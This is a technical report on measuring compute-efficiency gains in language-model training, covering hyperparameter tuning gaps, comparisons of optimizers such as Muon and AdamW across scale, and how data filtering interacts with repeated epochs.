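In their account of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues treat mixtures of experts as a scale-invariant gain of 2, the largest gain they put in that category. Forethought argues that this estimate is probably too small and that the gain should grow with compute. The evidence supports both criticisms for current designs. By Tian and colleagues' formula, a factor of 2 is about right at 10^20 FLOPs for a coarse model that activates an eighth of its experts. For the sparser, finer design they recommend, the estimate is too low by a factor of 2.3 at 10^20 FLOPs and 3.6 at 10^22. This error carries over into any historical total that includes such models.

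## How can tuning make a multiplier seem to change with scale?

A measured multiplier depends partly on how well researchers tuned each method. If they tune the new method carefully and the baseline badly, part of the apparent gain, called the tuning gap, will vanish once someone tunes the baseline equally well. The best settings change with model size, so the tuning gap can change too, and a method with a constant multiplier can then appear to have a growing or shrinking one.

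### Why the best settings move

Hyperparameters are the settings that a developer chooses before training. They include the learning rate, η (the size of each update), the batch size (the amount of text per update) and weight decay, λ, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step. AdamW, which Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, calls the reference optimizer for most language-model training, combines the learning rate and weight decay in one formula:

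new weight = (1 − ηλ) · old weight − η · u.

Here u is a running average of the gradient (the direction that raises the loss fastest), divided by the gradient's typical size. This division makes a weight move by roughly η per step, however large the gradient is.

The best learning rate falls as a network gets wider. Each unit in a layer adds up one term per input, and an update tends to push all of these terms the same way. Doubling the number of inputs therefore roughly doubles the effect of an update, so a rate that suited the narrow network is too high for the wide one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained small image classifiers between 256 and 8,192 units wide, and the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. Depth has a similar effect, because each step changes the residual total more when more layers contribute to it.

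Batch size and training length matter because each batch is a sample of the text, so every update contains noise. A larger batch has less noise and usually allows a higher learning rate. A longer run can use smaller steps, which average out more of the noise. Weight decay also has to suit the length of the run. By the formula above, about 37 percent of an update remains after 1/(ηλ) further steps, so the product ηλ determines how long the effect of each batch lasts.

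### How a reused setting creates a trend

Suppose a developer finds the best learning rate for a method at 10^18 FLOPs and reuses it in larger runs, although the best rate halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. (This is close to what happens if the best rate is inversely proportional to width and models grow in width and depth together.) Near its minimum, loss rises roughly with the square of the number of doublings between the rate used and the best rate. If the reused rate adds 1 percent to the reducible loss at 10^20 FLOPs, where it is 2 times too high, it adds about 4 percent at 10^22, where it is 4 times too high, and about 9 percent at 10^24, where it is 8 times too high.

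With a scaling exponent of 0.1, making up for an extra 1 percent of reducible loss takes 1.01^10 (about 1.1) times the compute, and making up for an extra 9 percent takes 2.4 times. The table shows the multiplier the developer would measure if the other method were well tuned at every size.

| Compute of the run with the reused rate | Old method reuses its rate, no real gain | Old method reuses its rate, real gain of 1.2 | New method reuses its rate, real gain of 1.2 |
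|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10^20 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10^24 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

In the "no real gain" column, the two methods are identical, and the whole multiplier comes from tuning one of them poorly. In the last column, a method with a constant gain of 20 percent appears to stop working at scale. The trend reverses if the developer copies the setting from a large model instead. The old method would then be worst tuned in the smallest runs, and a false gain of 2.4 at 10^18 FLOPs would disappear by 10^24.

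Giving both methods the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because those settings may suit one method better than the other. Similarly, the errors that Porian and colleagues found in Kaplan's scaling law came partly from using the same settings for models of different sizes.

### Rules for width and depth

The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting hyperparameters to a network's width, so that values tuned on a narrow model also suit a wide one. For Adam, the main rule is

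η = η_base · (base width / width).

In wider models, μP lowers the learning rate for the weight matrices inside the network and for the output layer, but keeps the original rate for the token embeddings. Lowering a single rate for everything would leave a wide model's embeddings almost untrained. This is why Yang and colleagues found that μP could beat the usual set-up even after they had tuned that set-up's learning rate.

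Their largest test was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They tuned its settings on a model with 40 million parameters, using 7 percent as much compute as the final run, and reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 in a rerun with the original settings. The settings may not explain the whole difference, because the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and also had lower numerical precision. In smaller tests, the best settings generally transferred only when the model used for tuning was at least about 256 units wide and four layers deep, and was trained for at least 5,000 steps. The best weight decay did not transfer.

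Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* why weight decay can stop the best learning rate from transferring to wider models. The 1/width rule relies on each update lining up with the network's inputs, which they found happens only briefly at the start of training. With large batches, each update combines so many examples that it no longer lines up closely with any one of them. From then on, an update should be the same fraction of the weights at every width. That fraction settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. A developer who divides η by 16 for a wider model should therefore multiply λ by 16. If λ stays the same, as it does with the common version of AdamW, the wide model's updates become too small.

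Kosson and colleagues showed this on models up to 2,048 units wide (about 1 billion parameters), trained on 20 billion tokens. They argue that μP's lasting benefit is a gentler start to training, which a different warmup schedule could sometimes provide instead.

The right rule for scaling the learning rate also depends on the architecture. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) proposes that the rate should fall as width^(−3/4) in transformers that keep their internal vectors at a fixed length. For a model 16 times wider, that means dividing the rate by 8, instead of by 16 as in μP. A developer who used μP to compare such a design with a standard transformer would set the rate too low for the normalized model only, by a factor of 2 at that width and by more at larger widths.

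*Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends μP to depth. Its method, CompleteP, divides each layer's contribution to the residual total by the number of layers, relative to a small base model. The best learning rate then stayed the same from 2 to 128 layers. In models with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, CompleteP saved 11.8 percent of compute over μP at the best shape, which had 32 layers (a multiplier of 1.13), and 34.4 percent in a narrow model with 179 layers (a multiplier of 1.52). Dey and colleagues attribute the increase to the μP baseline, whose settings drift further from the best ones as the network gets deeper. The measured multiplier therefore grows because of tuning, although with depth rather than compute.

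They also tried dividing by the square root of the number of layers, and found that settings did not transfer. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, got good transfer with both versions, and the square root gave a slightly lower loss in their largest model. They note that the code published with CompleteP did not follow the paper's rule for one small constant in AdamW. Dey and colleagues have since corrected errors in that code, but it is unclear whether those errors explain the disagreement.

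### Rules for training length and batch size

Published advice conflicts on how to adjust the learning rate for longer runs. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle*, cite one paper that recommends raising it as the amount of data grows, one that recommends lowering it, and one that recommends leaving it alone. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, at a fixed batch size, the best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps, so a run 100 times longer would need a tenth of the rate. Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay together on a model with 164 million parameters and found that, as the amount of data grew, the best learning rate hardly changed while the best weight decay fell.

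These results may describe much the same behaviour. Li and colleagues trained their model with every combination of five learning rates and five weight decays. Over the first 5 billion tokens, loss depended almost entirely on the learning rate. Later in training, runs with the same product of learning rate and weight decay had nearly identical loss curves, even when their learning rates differed eightfold. They call this trajectory invariance. From then on, a developer can lower the product by reducing either setting. A study that fixes weight decay could therefore find that the learning rate should fall, while one that tunes both could find that weight decay should fall instead.

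Trajectory invariance also reduces the compute needed for tuning, because a developer can fix one of the two settings and search over the other. But it appears only after enough updates. With batches of 8 million tokens, a run of 100 billion tokens had only about 12,500 updates, and its loss still depended mainly on the learning rate. A short test can therefore be sensitive to a different setting than the longer run it is meant to inform. Li and colleagues tested only one model size, so their results don't show how the best values change as models grow.

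When Mlodozeniec and colleagues increase the batch size by some factor, they multiply both the learning rate and weight decay by the square root of that factor. This rule worked in their experiments, though they expect it to fail for very large batches. It failed for Li and colleagues, whose best learning rate was lower with batches of 8 million tokens than with batches of half a million.

Many developers rely on fitted power laws instead of theory. They find the best setting at several small sizes or short training lengths, fit a curve and extend it to the large run. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes such a method for mixture-of-experts models. It extrapolates the best learning rate from short runs and leaves the batch size at whatever suits the hardware. However, Li and colleagues suspect that published laws for batch size are inaccurate for large batches because researchers fitted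 them only to small ones. There is little theory to use instead. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) still lists growing training length as a major challenge, and studies it in networks far simpler than a transformer.

A gain that fades with scale can be hard to distinguish from imperfect transfer of hyperparameters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate hyperparameters for 13 types of component instead of using one set of values throughout. A model with 50 million parameters needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss with the shared values as with the separate ones. When they transferred both sets of values to a model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 400 times the compute, the ratio was only 1.32. They say they don't know whether separate tuning matters less in large models or the transferred values are no longer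 the best ones. Repeating the search on the large model would take a great deal of compute.

### Muon's scaled weight decay

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of a tuning gap across model sizes. The paper is about Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of treating every number in it separately. Muon-SW, a variant with scaled weight decay, weakens the decay as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. Xin compared Muon-SW with Muon using constant weight decay in 81 runs on mixture-of-experts models with 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, each trained on 120 tokens per active parameter.

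Both methods first used the same settings, taken from a formula Microsoft AI had fitted for its own models. Xin then tuned each method separately. The table gives Muon-SW's lead in bits per byte, a form of loss that does not depend on how text is split into tokens.

| Active parameters | Lead at the shared setting | Lead after tuning | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
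| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

At the smallest size, Muon-SW's lead at the shared setting corresponded to a multiplier of 1.52. A fuller search over learning rate and weight decay, repeated with four random seeds, cut the lead to 0.0026 and the multiplier to 1.03. Muon-SW still won with all four seeds, so a small real gain probably remains.

The formula set ηλ too high for both methods. The best value was 0.19 times the formula's for constant decay and 0.27 times for Muon-SW. Muon-SW applies less decay in total, so the excess hurt it less. As the models grew, both best values moved closer to the formula's, and Muon-SW's untuned lead shrank. Its tuned lead was rising, so results from the shared setting alone would have wrongly suggested that the lead fades with scale.

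Xin converts the leads into multipliers only at the smallest size. The largest models used about 64 times more compute. If the scaling exponent is 0.1, the loss curve is a third flatter at the largest size, so the same lead in loss corresponds to a larger multiplier. By that estimate, the untuned multiplier stayed near 1.5 while the tuned one rose from about 1.04 to 1.10.

The evidence for the rise is much weaker than the evidence for the tuning gap. Xin, an independent researcher with a single GPU, used only one seed at the two larger sizes. The tuned lead rose by 0.0015, about twice the standard deviation between seeds at the smallest size. The fitted optimum also lay outside the tested range for Muon-SW at the middle size and for both methods at the largest. Xin varied only the product ηλ at the two larger sizes. At the smallest size, a fuller search lowered the lead by 0.0010, two thirds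 of the reported rise.

The study also fitted a power law to the best settings at the two smaller sizes. Extrapolated to the largest size, it gave values of ηλ that were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. Using them would raise the loss by 0.0014 for constant decay and 0.0020 for Muon-SW. If a developer tuned one method at full size and extrapolated the setting for the other, the error in the measured lead would be as large as the trend itself. The lead would be 0.0065 instead of 0.0051 if constant decay got the extrapolated value, and 0.0031 if Muon-SW did.

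With the main learning-rate schedule, the best ηλ for Muon-SW was 1.4 times the best ηλ for constant decay. With a schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run, the ratio was below one third. This difference remains unexplained, but it means that a tuning rule derived under one schedule may not work under another.

### What would count as equal tuning?

Researchers have known about unequal tuning for years. Xin cites Choi and colleagues (2019), who showed that optimizers change rank when all their hyperparameters are tuned, including those usually left at default values. AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training methods that Dahl and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes tuning budgets in its rules. Still, Ranganath writes that papers on language-model optimizers differ so much in tuning effort and other conditions that it is hard to tell a better optimizer from a weaker baseline.

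An equal tuning budget can mean an equal number of trials or equal compute. In a translation experiment by Yang and colleagues, the same compute covered either 5 trials on the full model, with 40 million parameters, or 64 trials on a model a quarter as wide. Settings from the 64 small trials, transferred to the full model with μP, gave a slightly better median result. An equal number of trials can also be unfair when one method has more hyperparameters, because 25 trials cover five values each of two hyperparameters but only about three values each of three. Established methods have another advantage, since researchers already know roughly where their good values lie. A more useful standard, which Xin's comparison doesn't meet at its two larger sizes, is that each method's best setting falls well inside the range searched at every size compared.

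Meeting that standard at large scale takes too much compute. Li and colleagues estimate that trying five learning rates and five batch sizes on a model with 3 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens takes roughly 10^22 FLOPs. For a frontier run of 5×10^26 FLOPs, the same grid would take more than 10^28 FLOPs, and comparing two methods this way would take 50 times as much compute as the run itself. Developers therefore have to rely on transferred settings in the largest runs. Most published rules were worked out for AdamW and fairly standard transformers, which may give the established method an advantage at large scale even where small-scale papers tend to favour the new one.

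## Do newer optimizers keep their advantage over AdamW?

Optimizers that update each weight matrix as a whole usually need less compute than AdamW, but researchers disagree about how much less and whether the saving shrinks as models grow. The dispute is mainly about Muon. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found a compute multiplier of about 1.9 over AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the multiplier for such optimizers fell from 1.4 in small models to 1.1 in larger ones. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues) found a steady 1.4. All three papers tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

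### From a gradient to an update

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. It works poorly when some weights have much larger gradients than others, because it uses the same learning rate for all of them.

AdamW avoids this problem by dividing each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size. To do this, it keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Ranganath puts the memory for these averages at about 8 gigabytes per billion parameters.

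AdamW treats the weights as one long list, although most of them belong to matrices. The gradient of a weight matrix is also a matrix and can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the gradient in each. A few directions usually have most of the strength, so the weights change mainly along those. Muon takes a running average of the gradient and replaces it with an approximation of UVᵀ, in which every strength is 1. The weights then change about as fast along the weak directions as along the strong ones.

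Calculating U and V exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down and applies a polynomial five times, each time changing every strength x to

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵.

Strengths of 0.5 and 0.1 become about 0.77 and 0.71, so a fivefold difference almost disappears.

Shampoo, an older method, keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, which record how the gradient's rows vary with each other and how its columns do. It raises both averages to the power −1/4, then multiplies the gradient by the first on the left and the second on the right. Without the averaging over past steps, this gives exactly UVᵀ, so Muon is a simplified Shampoo. SOAP uses the same two averages to rotate the gradient into coordinates where its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. Muon needs half as much memory as AdamW for its averages, while Shampoo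 and SOAP need more than AdamW.

### A saving of half

Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI found that the original version of Muon lost some of its advantage in larger models trained on more data. They added weight decay, because without it some weights grew too large in long runs. They also rescaled the update, because the original version changed each entry less in larger matrices. If a matrix has A rows and B columns, the squared entries of UVᵀ add up to the smaller of A and B, so a typical entry has size 1/√max(A, B). They multiplied the update by 0.2·√max(A, B), which makes its typical entry about the same size as in an AdamW update.

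They then trained five sizes of model, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 to 26 tokens per parameter. They tuned AdamW with a grid search and gave Muon the same settings. Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute. The fitted laws, which leave out the irreducible loss, are:

AdamW: L = 2.608·C^(−0.054)

Muon: L = 2.506·C^(−0.052)

AdamW has the larger exponent, so these curves imply that Muon's multiplier falls by about 8 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. Because of rounding, the drop could be as small as 4 percent or as large as 12, but the multiplier would fall in either case. However, the largest model used only 16 times as much compute as the smallest, so noise in a few runs could account for the difference in exponents.

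### A saving that fades

Wen and colleagues argue that many reported gains come from weak baselines. Several optimizer papers copied a learning rate of 6×10^(−4) from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for new optimizers.

They compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The main runs used 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, or one to eight times the usual optimum. Tuning had three stages:

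1. At six combinations of model size and data, they varied one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing helped.
2. They identified the hyperparameters whose best values moved with scale and retuned only those at six more combinations.
3. They fitted a formula to the twelve sets of results and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models.

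The formula was checked against a full search of AdamW settings at 1.2 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Its predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best loss found in the search.

Wen and colleagues measured speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW needs to match a new optimizer's loss at the same model size, divided by the number the new optimizer used. No optimizer's speed-up exceeded 1.4. For the matrix-based optimizers, which include Muon, SOAP and Kron, the speed-up was largest at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 at the next two sizes, and about 1.1 at 1.2 billion, the largest size tested. At that size, with 193 billion training tokens, Muon averaged 67.0 on ten benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.2. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW by 7 billion parameters, at 20 tokens per parameter.

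The speed-up from matrix-based optimizers shrank with model size, but at a given size it grew with more tokens, and SOAP and Kron overtook Muon at 160 tokens per parameter. A multiplier curve for these optimizers therefore depends on whether a developer uses extra compute for larger models or for longer training.

### The same models with different tuning rules

Qiu and colleagues used models with the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues did, though they put the parameter counts at 190 million to 1.4 billion. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly at the smallest size and used scaling rules to choose the settings for the larger sizes. The μP rule lowers AdamW's learning rate in wider models, but it leaves Muon's unchanged for weight matrices inside the network because Muon already fixes the strength of its updates. For every optimizer, they also made the shrinkage from weight decay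 at each step inversely proportional to width.

With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a multiplier of around 1.4. When Qiu and colleagues instead used the same learning rate and weight decay at every width, the gain quickly disappeared. When they lowered both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay in proportion to width, which works well for AdamW, its multiplier at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1, close to what Wen and colleagues found at about the same size.

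Standard weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. AdamW's η falls as models get wider, so a fixed λ gives roughly the right shrinkage, but Muon's η should stay the same, so a fixed λ shrinks the weights of wide models too much. A developer who scales both optimizers by AdamW's rules would therefore see Muon's advantage over AdamW fade.

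With a scaling exponent of 0.05, the drop from 1.4 to 1.1 corresponds to a change of only 1.2 percent in the loss, or just under 0.04 if the loss is 3.

Poor hyperparameter transfer probably explains some, but perhaps not all, of the decline that Wen and colleagues found. They retuned AdamW's weight decay as scale changed, but for Muon they retuned only the learning rate. At the largest size, they checked the extrapolated settings only for AdamW. However, they left a hyperparameter fixed only if one value stayed within 0.0064 of the best loss in all six initial combinations, and their largest model was only 1.5 times as wide as the largest one they had tuned directly, so an error of nearly 0.04 would be surprisingly large. Muon's gain had already shrunk somewhat across the sizes they tuned directly.

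The baseline of Qiu and colleagues also has a weakness, because they transferred AdamW's settings to larger models instead of repeating the full search. Doubling or halving the larger models' learning rate and weight decay didn't help, so the baseline is unlikely to be badly tuned.

### Baselines and batch sizes

| | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
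| Parameters | 399 million to 1.5 billion | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 190 million to 1.4 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 22 to 26 | 20 to 160 in the main runs | 20 |
| Tokens per batch | 0.8 to 2.1 million | At least 0.4 million | 0.13 million |
| AdamW's settings | Grid search | Three-stage search | Tuned at the smallest size, then scaled |
| Muon's settings | Copied from AdamW | Three-stage search | Tuned at the smallest size, then scaled |
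| Muon's multiplier | About 1.9 | Up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 | About 1.4 throughout |

The transfer rules may explain the different trends, but they don't explain why Liu and colleagues found a larger gain than the other two groups. Their AdamW baseline may have been weak. They used a learning rate of 9.1×10^(−4) at 545 million parameters, while in Wen and colleagues' sweeps at 520 million, the best rates were generally between 4×10^(−3) and 8×10^(−3). This evidence is only suggestive, because Liu and colleagues used the same low rate for Muon, which may have held it back too, and because the best rate can depend on details of the software. For example, Wen and colleagues traced one unusually low AdamW rate in earlier work to code that didn't fully shuffle the training text.

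Qiu and colleagues also call Liu's way of matching update sizes incorrect, because it makes the strength of Muon's updates grow as the square root of width unless the learning rate falls to compensate. The error was small in Liu's experiments. Width rose by 67 percent from the smallest model to the largest while the learning rate fell by 13 percent, so the updates became only about 13 percent stronger. The same rule could cause a real decline in Muon's advantage over a much larger range of model sizes.

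Batch size is another likely reason for the larger gain, since matrix-based optimizers tend to do better with large batches. Qiu and colleagues used the smallest batches of the three groups and therefore regard 1.4 as a lower bound. Their comparison at 20 tokens per parameter may also slightly understate Muon, because they found optimal ratios of 7.4 for Muon and 9.6 for Adam. Wen and colleagues use batch size to explain why a concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues (2025) ranked Muon below two variants of AdamW. The most heavily tuned tests in that study used batches of only 0.02 and 0.1 million tokens.

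Adam's advantage over SGD also depends on batch size. Gundlach and colleagues found almost identical scaling exponents for the two, which implies a nearly constant multiplier. Srećković and colleagues found that well-tuned SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients) nearly matches Adam with small batches, but Adam does better with larger ones. Because developers usually increase the batch size in larger runs, a multiplier that is constant at a fixed batch size could still grow with scale in practice, both for Adam over SGD and for Muon over AdamW.

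*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports that loss fell more steeply with data under Muon than under SGD, which would give Muon a growing advantage. The experiment used models with about 100 million parameters and batches of about 1 million tokens, and took the best of seven learning rates for each amount of data. But both optimizers used the same seven rates, up to 0.008, and SGD often needs much higher ones because it doesn't normalize its updates. The experiment also doesn't show whether Muon's exponent is larger than AdamW's.

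### Muon above 10 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues trained two versions of a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion total parameters, one with Muon and one with AdamW. After 1.2 trillion of a planned 5.7 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored 37.2 to AdamW's 29.3 on HumanEval, a programming test, but 43.2 to AdamW's 45.3 on BBH, a reasoning test. The learning rate had not yet fallen to its minimum. Wen and colleagues found that optimizers can change rank as the learning rate falls, so these scores are weaker evidence than a comparison of finished models.

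Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the largest comparison in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). They trained two mixture-of-experts models, using about 5×10^22 FLOPs per run. The smaller had 3 billion active and 30 billion total parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The larger had 8 billion active and 72 billion total parameters and was trained on 1 trillion. On the smaller model, with batches of 25 million tokens for both optimizers, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW. The model trained with Muon averaged 82.5 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 79.7 for the one trained with AdamW, and their coding averages were almost identical.

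On the larger model, Muon again had a lower loss than AdamW and scored higher in coding (63.5 to 59.0), but it scored lower in mathematics (80.8 to 84.0). This comparison is less controlled because the Muon run used batches twice as large and, unlike the AdamW run, increased the batch size gradually at the start. Like Liu and colleagues, Khona and colleagues set Muon's learning rate by matching update sizes instead of searching for the best rate for each optimizer.

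These results are evidence against Wen and colleagues' prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. The larger NVIDIA model had 8 billion active parameters and used about eight times the compute of the run in the prediction. The results don't directly refute the prediction, because the NVIDIA models were trained on 125 and 1,000 tokens per active parameter instead of 20, and Wen and colleagues had found that more data favours matrix-based optimizers. Lower loss at equal data also doesn't show whether the compute multiplier is nearer 1.1 or 1.9.

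The standard code for SOAP has a problem that became severe only in larger models. To save time, it updates SOAP's rotation only every ten steps or so and leaves out the current gradient. In a 621-million-parameter model trained on large batches, the loss oscillated and then recovered. With 8 billion parameters, training diverged. Updating the rotation at every step with the current gradient solved the problem, and a refined version slightly outperformed Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model. A developer who tried only the standard code would have concluded that SOAP's gain disappears at scale.

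Muon and SOAP also stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. Larger batches let developers spread a run over more chips and finish sooner, a benefit that a multiplier in FLOPs leaves out. But most of these comparisons also leave out the optimizer's own arithmetic, which Liu and colleagues say typically adds 1 to 3 percent to the time for the rest of a training step. *Dion* (2025) discusses a theoretical estimate of 0.5 percent for a model with 405 billion parameters, and notes that it assumes no chip repeats another's work. Liu's distributed version of Muon does repeat some, so its actual overhead at that size would be higher.

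### Momentum with a longer memory

A different approach claims a multiplier that grows with scale. AdamW usually averages the gradient over roughly the last ten steps, however long the run is. Ferbach and colleagues, in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, argue that the useful signal in language data is spread over longer and longer stretches as training goes on. Their optimizer, ADANA, keeps a fraction

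β(t) = 1 − δ/(δ + t)

of the old average at step t, usually with δ = 8. The average then covers about an eighth of the run so far, or 1,000 steps at step 8,000 and 100,000 at step 800,000.

Such a long average can make training unstable if it influences the update too much. In classical methods of this kind, the average's weight grows in proportion to t. ADANA slows this growth to (1 + t)^(1−κ), where κ is a new hyperparameter, and adds the current gradient separately. It also makes weight decay fall as 1/t.

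Ferbach and colleagues tested models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. With ADANA's hyperparameter κ set to 0.85, its multiplier over AdamW rose with scale to about 1.4. With κ set to 0.75, the multiplier shrank with scale. Muon's multiplier also shrank in the same experiments. Whether ADANA's advantage grew or shrank therefore depended on κ, which a developer testing only small models could easily set wrongly.

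The gain may grow because larger models trained for more steps while AdamW's memory stayed at ten steps. Every run used batches of about 65,500 tokens, so the number of steps rose from about 14,000 for the smallest model to 800,000 for the largest. But developers normally use much larger batches for large models. With 4 million tokens per batch, the largest run would have only about 13,000 steps, fewer than the smallest run had. In preliminary tests by Ferbach and colleagues, the gain seemed to extend to larger batches when ADANA's settings were adjusted for them.

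The results for the largest models also depend on extrapolation, because Ferbach and colleagues searched for good learning rates only in models with up to 664 million parameters and used a fitted formula for larger ones. An error in AdamW's formula could produce some of the apparent growth in ADANA's advantage, and an error in Muon's could produce some of the decline in Muon's. The small batches also put Muon at a disadvantage, so its decline in this test only weakly supports the decline that Wen and colleagues found.

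## Why might careful data filtering help small runs more than large ones?

A strict filter leaves less text to train on. A small run ends before using all of that text, but a large run has to repeat it many times, and a model learns less from each repeat. The filter's compute multiplier can therefore fall as runs get longer, and eventually drop below 1. Poor text may also harm large models less, which would lower the multiplier even without repetition, but the evidence for that is more mixed.

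### What a filter removes

Most training text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from the part of the archive that predates 2023, then filtered them in three stages. First, hand-written rules removed pages such as spam and non-English text. Next, they removed duplicates. Finally, a simple classifier scored each remaining page by how closely it resembled examples of good text, drawn from instruction-style answers and popular posts on a Reddit forum for plain explanations, and they kept the top-scoring 10 percent. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 percent of the original pool.

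### What a repeated token is worth

An epoch is one full pass through the training text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to measure what further epochs add. Up to four epochs cost almost nothing. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. After that, the value of a repeat decays roughly exponentially. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats (epochs minus one), the whole run is worth

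D′ = U + 15·U·(1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens, where 15 is a fitted constant. However long the run, D′ never exceeds 16 times U.

Suppose a filter keeps 1 trillion tokens from a pool of 10 trillion. The table applies the formula to runs of different lengths, with all token counts in trillions. The last column shows how many raw tokens one filtered token must be worth for the filter to break even.

| Tokens in the run | Epochs, filtered | Worth in fresh tokens | Epochs, unfiltered | Worth in fresh tokens | Break-even quality |
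|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Under 1 | 0.1 | Under 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 | Under 1 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 15 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 | 4 | 37.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.0 | 10 | 77.7 | 4.9 |

In the run of 0.1 trillion tokens, the filter has no downside, because the filtered text is still ten times what the run can use. In the run of 15 trillion, repetition reduces the value of the filtered text by a third and that of the raw text by less than 1 percent. If a fresh filtered token is worth two raw ones and the model size is fixed, the filter's compute multiplier is 2 in the small run and 1.4 in the large one. It falls to 1 at about 28 trillion tokens. A weaker filter, whose tokens are worth 1.3 raw ones, has a multiplier of 0.9 at 15 trillion.

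More recent measurements suggest that repeated text is worth less than this. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters and compared every run on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five epochs in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues puts that point at about 25 epochs. Based on the new measurements at 300 tokens per parameter, the filtered 15-trillion-token run in the table would be worth less than 8 trillion fresh tokens, not 10.1 trillion. Repetition can also make a model worse, which the older formula rules out. In about a quarter of the cases that Chai and Xiong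 could check, a model trained on repeated text ended with a higher loss than one that stopped after a single epoch.

Their results also make the cost depend on model size. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte, is about

0.0203·z^1.07, where z = R · parameters / unique tokens.

For the filtered run of 15 trillion tokens, this gives 0.014 for a model with 50 billion parameters and 0.16 for one with 500 billion. For the unfiltered run, it gives almost zero for both. These values are only rough estimates, because both models are far larger than any that Chai and Xiong trained on this grid. But they observed the same tendency directly. With a fixed collection of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A strict filter therefore puts a large model at a greater disadvantage than a small one trained on the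 same text for the same number of epochs.

### The first crossover, in image models

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) argues that the right filter depends on compute. Its experiments used CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and are not language models. The pool had 128 million image-caption pairs, and the filter kept the 10 percent whose captions matched the images best. After each model had trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the one trained on filtered data led the one trained on raw data by 7.5 percentage points, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million pairs, the model trained on raw data was ahead. By then the other model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times.

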